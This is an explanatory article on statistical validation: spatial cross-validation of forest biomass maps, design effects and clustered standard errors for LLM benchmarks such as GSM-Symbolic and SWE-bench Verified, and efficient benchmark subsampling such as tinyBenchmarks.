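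If an analyst splits the 200 plots at random into ten folds, nearly every test plot has almost identical plots from the same stand in the training data, so the estimated error is zero. Measuring 100 plots per stand instead of ten would leave the estimate at zero and the map's actual error at 80.

### From half the variation to almost none

Ploton and colleagues used logging companies' measurements of 11.8 million trees in 191,563 plots, spread over 113 concessions in five countries. They averaged the plots within one-kilometre squares and removed squares with too few plots, thin tree cover or recent disturbance, which left 28,225 squares. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict biomass from 36 satellite, climate, terrain and soil variables.

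The spatial test grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass.

| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10 folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial split, 44 folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model: predict the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

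Under the spatial split, the model's error was only about 5% smaller than the error from predicting the same value everywhere. Roberts, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2017) had already warned that cross-validation seriously underestimates error when it ignores spatial structure in ecological data.

In a second spatial test, Ploton and colleagues took one test square at a time and deleted all training squares within a radius that they varied. R² was 0.50 with no deletion, 0.15 when the nearest training square was about 50 km away, and practically zero beyond 100 km. They skipped test squares whose climate or satellite readings would have fallen outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar conditions are not an obvious explanation for the drop in R².

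Ploton and colleagues also trained a model on latitude and longitude alone, and it did about as well as the full model at every distance. The 36 variables were also enough to predict a square's position to within about 25 km. The full model had apparently used satellite and climate readings to identify where a square was, then predicted its biomass from nearby training squares. A published world map of nematodes (tiny soil worms) showed a similar pattern. Its reported R² was 0.86 under a random split, and they got 0.80 from coordinates alone.

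These comparisons are the most robust part of the paper because they evaluate two models on the same test, so they don't depend on which distance best represents the map. The general conclusion is easier to dispute. Ploton and colleagues called random splits "inherently invalid" for spatial data, because nearby observations are almost always correlated.

### Randomness from the design

Wadoux and colleagues reply that correlation between neighbours does not invalidate a test if the test locations are a probability sample of the mapped area. Their argument starts from a finished map. The true biomass of each cell on the map is a fixed number, and so is the map's error there. Let e(s) be the squared error in cell s, and N the number of cells. The quantity of interest is the average

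M = (1/N) · Σ e(s)

If n test cells are drawn at random, with replacement for simplicity, every cell is equally likely to come up and no draw affects another. The average of e(s) over the n draws is therefore an unbiased estimate of M with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of e(s) over the map. This holds even if neighbouring cells have nearly identical errors or a test cell lies right beside a training plot, because the randomness comes from the sampling design and not from nature. Neyman's 1934 case for random selection rested on the same reasoning, applied to people rather than map cells.

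De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, trace much of the dispute to two meanings of independence. Ploton and colleagues count two places as dependent if knowing the biomass of one helps to predict the biomass of the other, which is a property of the forests or of a statistical model of them. Wadoux and colleagues count two test locations as independent if choosing one has no effect on the choice of the other, which is a property of the sampling design. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, defend spatial splits for clustered data but accept that a simple random sample of the target area guarantees i.i.d. data.

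In the example of the forest stands, the three ways of testing give these average errors, in tonnes per hectare:

| | 20 of 100 stands measured | All 100 stands measured |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error over the map | 80 | 0 |
| Random split of the measured plots | 0 | 0 |
| Split that holds out whole stands | 100 | 100 |
| New test locations drawn at random from the map | 80, apart from sampling error | 0 |

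Holding out whole stands gives the wrong figure in both columns because it tests the model only in stands where it has no measurements. The random split gives the right figure once the measured plots cover the whole map. The near-copies of each test plot in the training data don't invalidate the test, because most places on the map have near-copies there too.

### Simulated surveys of known maps

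A random sample of test locations usually requires new fieldwork, and many teams have only the data they trained on. Wadoux and colleagues therefore also compared ways of splitting such data. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 training cells from it, trained a random forest on them, and compared each estimate of the model's error with the actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three layouts of the training cells.

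When the training cells lay on a regular grid or were a simple random sample, random cross-validation was nearly unbiased. When they were clustered, it was too optimistic, because the test cells were closer to training cells than most of the map was. Both kinds of spatial split were too pessimistic in all three layouts. The worst was the one that deleted training cells within 350 km of each test cell, which could remove a quarter of the study area at a time, including most places whose environment resembled the test cell's. A separate random sample of 500 test cells gave the right error on average in every layout.

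Wadoux and colleagues' simulation treated as the true biomass one of the maps that Ploton and colleagues had questioned. That map had been made with the same kind of satellite data that the simulation used as predictors, so the random forest probably had an easier task than predicting biomass in a real forest. This affects the size of the errors more than the direction of the biases, which depends on where the training cells lie. A bigger problem for their reply is that Ploton and colleagues' plots were heavily clustered, and random splits were too optimistic when the samples were clustered.

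The four researchers who wrote the reply examined this the following year in the paper led by de Bruin. They treated maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth and tested five layouts of about 5,000 training points, one of them copied from Ploton and colleagues' plots in central Africa. When the points were spread evenly or randomly, random cross-validation estimated the error to within 10% of its true value in nearly all samples, while spatial blocks always overestimated it. For the layout copied from central Africa, spatial blocks came closest, though they still slightly underestimated the error for biomass, and the other methods mostly underestimated the error by a wide margin. De Bruin and colleagues add that nobody can tell in advance how large the blocks should be.

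They proposed a third option for moderately clustered data, which is to keep the random split but count errors in thinly sampled areas more heavily:

estimated error = √( Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ )

Here eᵢ is the squared error at test point i, and wᵢ is one divided by the sampling density around it. The weighted average had less bias than spatial blocks in every layout without large gaps, but it cannot account for errors in areas with no samples. When surveyors have measured only 20 of the 100 stands, every error in the random split is zero, so any weighted average of them is also zero.

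### Making the test resemble the map

Wadoux and colleagues note that researchers have checked some global maps with probability samples. Meyer and Pebesma doubt that this will happen for maps that would require soil samples or worm counts from around the world. Makers of such maps merge whatever datasets exist, and these come mainly from Europe and North America. Meyer and Pebesma advise making the predictions in cross-validation resemble those the map requires.

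Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, describe a way to do this that works on large datasets:

1. For every location on the map, measure the distance to the nearest training point.
2. For each candidate split, measure the distance from every test point to the nearest training point outside its fold.
3. Choose the split for which the two sets of distances are most alike.

To compare the distances, let G_map(r) be the share of map locations that have a training point within distance r, and G_test(r) the same share for the test points. The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

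W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr

If the training points are spread evenly or at random, the method returns a random split. In the example with 20 measured stands, a matching split would give a fifth of the test plots a training plot in their own stand, and the rest would have none. The estimated error would be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100, or 80 tonnes, which is correct. In simulations on a map of Spain and Portugal, splits with a smaller W gave better estimates of the true error.

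Test points can differ from the mapped area in their environmental conditions as well as in their distance from the training data. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) simulated surveys that sampled one end of an environmental gradient more heavily, and found that matching distances did not remove the bias. Wadoux and colleagues had criticized Brenning's earlier work for promoting spatial splits, and he and Suesse now agree that separating test points from training points is not enough. They generate test cases at many distances from the training data, then weight them so that both the distances and the environmental conditions occur in the same proportions as on the map, much as pollsters weight respondents to match the electorate. In the simulations, this method nearly eliminated the bias for random, clustered and environmentally skewed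 samples.

Their real example is a map of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. A random split therefore tests the model mostly in cities, although most of the map is countryside. The weighted estimates of error were typically 15–35% lower than the others. If they are right, the random split was too pessimistic here, whereas in central Africa it was too optimistic. Nobody knows the map's true error, so the evidence that the weighted estimates are better comes from the simulations. Weighting also reduced the effective sample size to 63, because a small number of stations carried most of the weight, and any remaining bias would reduce it further.

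### What each split estimates

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation with a wider range of layouts. They conclude that only a probability sample of the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, as Wadoux and colleagues had argued, and that every way of splitting existing data is a substitute. The substitutes estimate different errors:

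| Test | Where it measures the error | When this matches the average over the map |
|---|---|---|
| New random sample of locations | Over the mapped area | Always, apart from sampling error |
| Random split | At places like the sampled ones, and as close to training data | The training points are spread evenly or at random over the map |
| Spatial split | In areas away from the training data | Most of the map is about equally far from the data and equally hard to predict |
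| Matched or weighted split | Over the mapped area, as far as the data allow | The test cases include all the distances and conditions found on the map |

A split can therefore be judged only against a stated target. A logging company mapping the gaps between plots in its own concessions needs the error at short distances, which a random split of those plots can estimate. An ecologist applying the central African model to an unsurveyed forest hundreds of kilometres away needs the error at long distances, so Ploton and colleagues' figure of nearly zero is more relevant than 0.53. A government reporting the carbon in all its forests needs the average error across them, which neither split estimates unless the plots' locations happen to be representative of those forests. The dispute over random splits in language data likewise confused two targets, more text from the same collection and text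 from a new one.

According to R-bloggers' *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, the gap between the places with observations and the places that need predictions is often crucial to whether a model can be trusted. An average over the map can hide that gap. Meyer and Pebesma point out that a single accuracy figure for a world map hides differences between continents, so a user who cares about one region needs an estimate for that region.

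No split can reliably estimate a map's accuracy if the area to be mapped differs too much from the training data. In the 2026 rerun, when all the training points lay outside that area, the spatial and matched splits both gave estimates that were too optimistic, because the new area differed from the training data more than parts of the training data differed from one another. Meyer and Pebesma recommend greying out places where the predictors are too unlike anything in the training data. They call the rest of the map the model's *area of applicability*. When Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only errors inside that area, the cross-validation estimates came closer to the true error. The accuracy estimate then applies only to that part of the map, which is smaller with a random split because the cut-off depends on how much the test points differed from the training data.

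## GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench: test problems that share a source

Test problems that share a source tend to be about equally hard for a model, so a benchmark made of them contains fewer independent items than it lists. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 arithmetic problems, but they are 50 versions of each of 100 question templates. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from only 12 software projects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects scores on both benchmarks. When 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from ten templates instead of 100, scores varied about three and a half times as much from one draw to the next. The usual 95% interval then contained the true score only about half the time.

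### Fifty versions of one question

GSM8K is a benchmark of school-level word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into *templates* by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number, and used a program to fill in each template 50 times.

GSM-Symbolic tested models on 50 sets of 100 problems, with each set containing one version of each of the same 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. This spread reflects only the changes of names and numbers, so it doesn't show how much the score would move with 100 different questions.

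In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report or request from a real software project, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. Five projects supply over 80% of the tasks, according to Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Django, a framework for building websites, alone supplies 46%, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026).

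Coding benchmarks differ greatly in how they spread their tasks across sources. The figures below come from the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), *MemTrace* (2026), and Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Mobile | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 | 45 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 42 |
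| SWE-EVO | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| SWE-Bench++ | 11,133 | 3,971 | 3 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | 1.2 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 87 | 1.1 |

Small subsets can save a lot of computing. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, with many tasks from Django, that needs 5 gigabytes of storage instead of 130. The subset resembles the full benchmark in difficulty and average performance, but matching on some characteristics does not guarantee matching on others, as with the 29 Italian census districts that Neyman criticized.

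### Deriving the design effect

Suppose a test has R sources with m problems from each, so that n = Rm. Write the score on problem j from source i as

Xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over all sources, aᵢ is how much better than average the model does on source i, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining difference for that problem. Let σ_b² be the variance of a (between sources), σ_w² the variance of e (within a source), and σ² their sum. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that lies between sources:

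ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

It equals 0 if a problem's source has no bearing on the score, and 1 if all problems from a source get the same score. If the designer draws the sources independently, and then the problems within each source, the variance of the average score follows in four steps:

1. The average score is μ, plus the average of the R values of a, plus the average of the n values of e.
2. Its variance is therefore σ_b²/R + σ_w²/n.
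3. Since R = n/m, the first term equals mσ_b²/n.
4. Replacing σ_b² with ρσ² and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)σ² gives

Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For n independent problems, the variance would be σ²/n, so the other factor is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula for the design effect to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The standard deviation grows by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect, and the effective sample size is again n divided by the design effect.

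Qiu estimates ρ for GSM-Symbolic at 0.74. With ten versions of each template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.66. The standard deviation is √7.66 = 2.77 times as large as for independent problems, and 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

| Templates × versions | Design effect | Multiple of the standard deviation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
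| 50 × 2 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 57 |
| 20 × 5 | 3.96 | 1.99 | 25 |
| 10 × 10 | 7.66 | 2.77 | 13 |

Adding more versions of each template hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches R/ρ as m grows. Ten templates are therefore equivalent to at most 13.5 independent problems. With the same ρ, all 5,000 problems in GSM-Symbolic would be equivalent to about 134 independent problems.

A much smaller ρ can matter if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts come from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4. Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a group. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts. With a ρ of 0.258, those answers had an effective sample size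 of 407.

### Standard errors for grouped questions

An analyst can also estimate the extra variance from the test results themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing every benchmark score with its *standard error*, an estimate of how much the average would vary between draws of the questions. For independent questions with scores sᵢ and average s̄, the formula is

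SE = √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed.

For questions in groups, Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists already use. Let s_ic be the score on question i from source c. Then

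SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

The added sum runs over all pairs of questions that share a source. A pair's product is positive if the model did better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. Apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1, the same result comes from adding up the deviations within each source, squaring the totals and summing them:

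SE_clustered ≈ (1/n) · √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Suppose a reading test has four passages with five questions each, and a model gets every question right on three passages and every question wrong on the fourth. Its average score is 75%. The deviations from that average sum to 1.25 for each of the first three passages and −3.75 for the fourth, so the clustered standard error is √18.75/20, or 21.7 points. The ordinary formula gives about 10 points. The larger figure is right because the test has, in effect, only four questions.

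Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same 250 arithmetic questions in each of ten languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
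| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but nearly three times the effective sample size.

Shared sources affect comparisons between models less when the models answer the same questions, as on GLUE. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is 1 − r times what it would be with separate sets of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models, so using the same questions removes 30–70% of the variance. Sources still matter if each model outperforms the other on some of them. In that case, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences between the models' scores.

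### A population from which nobody drew

All these intervals depend on treating the questions as a random sample from a larger population, although nobody actually drew them from one. Miller supposes that they were "drawn at random from a (hypothetical, infinite, unseen) super-population", and the generalized accuracy that NIST reports is based on the same idea.

The 12 projects in SWE-bench are popular open-source software, not a random selection from all software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company chose 500 of the original tasks. Developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI discarded the 68% in which at least one of three reviewers had found a serious flaw. From the rest, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour, and filled the remaining places at random. OpenAI therefore used random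 selection to choose which tasks to review and which of the easier remaining tasks to keep, but not to choose the projects they came from. Brand and Denain add that the screening favoured small, clearly described problems, and 87% of the final tasks are bug fixes.

Anthropic defends the premise by arguing that the original conclusions should generally hold if someone built a new benchmark with the same distribution of difficulty. This makes the interval modestly useful, because a lead within the margin would be unreliable even under ideal conditions. A lead outside the margin is less conclusive. When Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, scores fell by more than ten times the margin of error.

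Without a random draw, it is also unclear which items to treat as a group. Anthropic advises grouping questions by the "unit of randomization", such as a passage of text. *GYROval* (2026), citing the economist Alberto Abadie and others, likewise notes that the need for clustering depends on how the data were sampled, and that correlation within groups isn't enough to establish it. Nobody chose the repositories in SWE-bench at random, so the analyst has to decide what the claim is about. If it is about more tasks from the same 12 projects, the projects are fixed and add no uncertainty, but if it is about other Python projects, they are at best 12 draws from a larger population.

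With unequal groups, the design effect is 1 + ρ(Σmᵢ²/n − 1), where mᵢ is the number of tasks from project i and n is the total number of tasks. Django has 230 of the 500 tasks, so it contributes 230²/500, or about 106, to Σmᵢ²/n. The other 11 projects contribute at least 13, however their 270 tasks are divided. Even with Qiu's typical ρ for SWE-bench, which is only 0.034, the design effect is at least 5. The 500 tasks therefore provide as much evidence about other projects as at most about 100 independent tasks would. Using the average of 42 tasks per project, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes as a reasonable approximation, would give about 210 instead, because the average ignores Django's size.

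### Ten templates or a hundred

Qiu tested whether the design effect correctly predicts the scatter of real scores. He used GSM-Symbolic's main set and its two variants with altered difficulty, P1 and P2, which together have 250 templates from the same 100 GSM8K questions. He ran a small mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, 64 times on each of 20 versions of every template. He then repeatedly assembled tests of 100 problems, always with 40 from the main set and 30 from each variant, and changed only the number of templates the problems came from. He scored each problem by *pass@1*, the share of 16 attempts that were correct.

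| Templates × versions | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51 |

*Coverage* is the share of 1,000 tests whose interval contained the true score (here, the score on the whole pool of problems). The ordinary interval extended about 6.8 points either side of the average in every row because its formula uses a count of 100 problems regardless of their source. With ten templates, 6.8 points is less than one standard deviation.

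A planner would want to know this before running the test, so Qiu estimated ρ on templates from 15 of the original questions and used it to predict how much results would vary across tests made from the other 85. For ten templates, the predicted standard deviation, using the textbook design effect, was 2.77 times that of the 100-template test, while the measured ratio was 3.52.

### The finite-population correction

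The textbook formula went wrong because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. For t draws without replacement from a pool of T, the variance of the average has an extra factor, the *finite-population correction*:

(1 − t/T) · σ²/t

If t equals T, the test includes the whole pool and this source of error vanishes.

The 100-template test used 40 of the 85 main templates, 30 of the 85 P1 templates and 30 of the 40 P2 templates, so the corrections are 0.53, 0.65 and 0.25. Their average, weighted by the number of problems from each set, is 0.48, so the variance from the choice of templates is less than half of what the textbook formula gives. The ten-template test used 4, 3 and 3 templates from the same sets, and its average correction is 0.95.

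With ρ = 0.74, measure both variances in units of σ²/n:

- 100 templates: 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.48 = 0.62, instead of 1
- Ten templates: 0.26 + 7.4 × 0.95 = 7.3, instead of 7.66

The ratio of the variances is 11.8, and its square root is 3.4. Qiu's full formula, which uses separately estimated variances and corrects for the limited number of versions, gives 3.49. Nearly all of the change comes from the 100-template test, which is more accurate than the textbook formula predicts because it includes so much of the pool.

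These predictions are medians over 20 ways of choosing the 15 pilot questions. Individual predictions erred by −13% to +16%.

The correction applies only to claims about the pool. It does not apply to claims about how the model would do on all arithmetic questions of this kind, even if the test uses half of Qiu's templates, so the standard error of a 100-template test is then about 3.4 points, not 2.7. The ordinary interval does not include the correction, so Qiu widens it by the textbook factor of 2.77 rather than 3.5. This gives a standard error of 9.4 points for the ten-template test, close to the measured 9.2.

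### Forty programming tasks

For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used published records of which of the 500 tasks each of 129 AI systems had solved. He compared 40 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark with 40 tasks from a few randomly chosen repositories. He estimated ρ and the variances from ten of the systems and took the measured figures from the other 119. All ratios below are relative to 40 random tasks, for which the standard deviation was 7.1 points.

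| Repositories × tasks | Textbook prediction | Prediction with finite-population correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

Forty tasks from two repositories give about as much precision as 40/1.25², or about 26, random tasks. Five tasks from each of eight repositories give slightly more precision than 40 random tasks. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them is close to dividing the benchmark into strata and sampling from each, as Neyman recommended.

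Repositories matter much less than templates because tasks within one project can differ widely. The figures are for a typical system, but ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, and for a quarter of them, using two repositories raised the standard deviation by at least 37%.

Concentrating the tasks also biases the score. Qiu gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection, so in samples from two repositories, Django supplied about a seventh of the tasks on average instead of nearly half. This lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points relative to the full benchmark. Counting both the variance and a bias of 3.5 points, the 40 tasks estimate the score only about as accurately as 22 random ones. Weighting the results by task difficulty removed most of the bias and cut the standard deviation to about 5.5 points. Weighting by repository could not fully correct a test of 40 tasks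 from one repository, because nine of the 12 repositories have too few tasks to be eligible.

Some errors in a benchmark do not affect its confidence intervals, just as selection bias did not affect those of the 2021 vaccination surveys. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. About 59% of those tasks, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests or descriptions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

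Spreading tasks over many projects doesn't prevent bias either. ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks come from 87 projects, so they should be close to independent, but Pigott chose them because they are difficult for current models. The average score on them is therefore a poor guide to performance on programming tasks that weren't chosen for difficulty.

### When there are too few sources

The clustered standard error estimates the variance between sources from the sources in the test, so it is unreliable when there are only a few. With a single source, it is zero because the scores' deviations from their average add up to zero. *GYROval* mentions a rule of thumb of about 50 groups.

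Qiu tried a similar method, the *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole sources from the test at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The spread of these scores gives the interval. On GSM-Symbolic, nominal 95% intervals had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten, so there is no sharp cut-off. On SWE-bench, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

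Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect worked better, because ρ came from data outside the test. Coverage rose to 93–98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic tests and 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with one repository. But the outside data must be separate from the test. Qiu first split the GSM-Symbolic templates within each difficulty level, and found that most of the questions behind the pilot templates were also in the other part, as templates from a different level. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) avoids this kind of overlap by keeping 858 private tasks from a separate set of repositories.

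Such a pilot took 2,560 model runs for GSM-Symbolic, compared with 1,600 for one complete test, so it is worthwhile only if a team will use the result many times. For SWE-bench, published results serve as a free pilot, and results from three earlier systems gave predictions nearly as good as those from ten.

### Two warnings about the formula

The correction works less well for *pass@16*, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The score does not move in proportion to the model's success rate, and its ρ has to be estimated separately. Qiu's 15 pilot questions gave a median ρ of 0.28, but the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on the questions. The widened intervals had 85% coverage with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

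A larger pilot of 24 questions raised these figures to 88% and 82%, so poor estimates of ρ explain part of the failure. The textbook formula may also omit features of the sampling that matter more for pass@16, and Qiu could not separate the two causes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows a comparable problem with estimated cutoffs. In a dataset of 25,028 rows from 500 questions, the effective sample size was 812 when calculated from the design effect and about 1,300 when calculated from the scatter across repeated resamples.

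The other warning is that the formula can fit well even when the groups are not known to be sources. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems without source labels. Qiu sorted them into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, then built tests that each contained all the problems from 12 groups. He treated the groups as sources and predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times that of tests with a fixed mix of groups. The measured ratio was 2.87, and widening the intervals raised their coverage from 58% to 95%.

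The scores varied because the mix of subjects and levels changed from one test to the next, so the variation doesn't show that problems in the same group share a source. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The design effect applies to any grouping that explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. On SWE-bench, too, the typical ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012 after Qiu removed differences in task difficulty, so much of the apparent effect of repositories comes from some having harder tasks than others.

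### Small tests

Even when questions are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), is too narrow for a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

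The fault is clearest for a perfect score. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of correct answers, so it is zero when p̂ = 1. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly would get an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, which calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. For a perfect score, the interval's lower end is n/(n + 1.96²), or 84% for 20 questions. A Bayesian interval that starts with all accuracies equally likely has almost the same lower end.

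They also simulated questions in groups. With little data, clustered standard errors were again too small, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. The test favoured the Bayesian analysis, because the simulated data came from the model it assumed. In further simulations with other assumptions about accuracy, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones.

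The Wilson interval does not correct for shared sources by itself. Suppose a model solves all 100 problems in a test made from ten GSM-Symbolic templates. The interval's lower end is 96% if n is 100, and 77% if n is the effective sample size of 13. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this substitution a first-order heuristic. The ρ used to calculate the effective sample size has to come from other results, because a test with no wrong answers has no variance to divide between and within templates.

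## Scoring language models on a sample of questions or conversations

Running one model through all of HELM, a suite of language-model tests, can cost more than $9,000 in fees. A company that wants to know how well its chatbot serves customers also has to pay people to read and grade conversations. Evaluators therefore often score only a sample of the questions or conversations and estimate the result for the full set. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on ways to do this for benchmarks.

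Many of these methods use earlier models' results to pick informative questions. The main alternative is to draw questions at random with known probabilities. Picked questions often give smaller errors when a new model resembles the earlier ones, but random questions are safer when the new model is much better than the earlier ones. For conversations with a deployed system, random selection also prevents a bias that evaluators cannot detect from the graded conversations alone.

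### How tinyBenchmarks picks 100 questions

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cut it to 100 questions. They had published results for 395 models, and used three-quarters of the models to pick the questions and the rest to check the choice. The method has five steps:

1. Record which questions each earlier model answered correctly.
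2. Fit an *item response theory* (IRT) model, a tool from educational testing. It gives each language model a list of abilities θ, and each question a difficulty β and a list α of how much it draws on each ability.
3. Sort the questions into 100 clusters with similar values of α and β.
4. Keep the question nearest the centre of each cluster, which is the cluster's *anchor*.
5. Test the new model on the anchors, and weight each anchor by its cluster's share of all the questions.

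In the second step, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(β − α·θ))

where α·θ multiplies each ability by the question's need for it and adds up the results. In the fifth step, an anchor that stands for 280 of the 14,000 questions counts for 2% of the score.

Polo and colleagues also use the new model's answers to estimate its abilities and predict its results on the remaining questions. They then take a weighted average of this prediction and the anchor score. The anchor score gets the weight b²/(b² + v), where b is the typical bias of the predictions and v is the variance of the anchor score. Testing more anchors reduces v but not b, so the anchor score gets more weight.

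On MMLU, the average error was about 2 percentage points, even for the newest models in the collection. Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid increase in ability could cause larger errors, and recommend updating the questions regularly using results from newer models.

### When the new model is much stronger

Earlier results cannot be used to tell apart questions that every earlier model got wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, including 300 that no earlier model solved. A method that groups questions only by past results puts all 300 in one cluster, so a single anchor question determines 30% of the score. If a new model can solve 150 of the 300, it gets credit for either none or all of them, an error of 15 points. The average score on 100 random questions has a typical error of at most 5 points, whatever the model.

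Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, they divided the models at random into "earlier" and "new" ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weaker half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points for four of the methods.

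| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks' blended estimate | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random questions, with a regression fitted to earlier models' scores | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Average of random questions, corrected with predictions | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

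For similar models, the regression did about as well on random questions as tinyBenchmarks did on carefully picked ones. So most of the gain over a plain average came from learning how results on a few questions relate to the full score, not from choosing the questions carefully.

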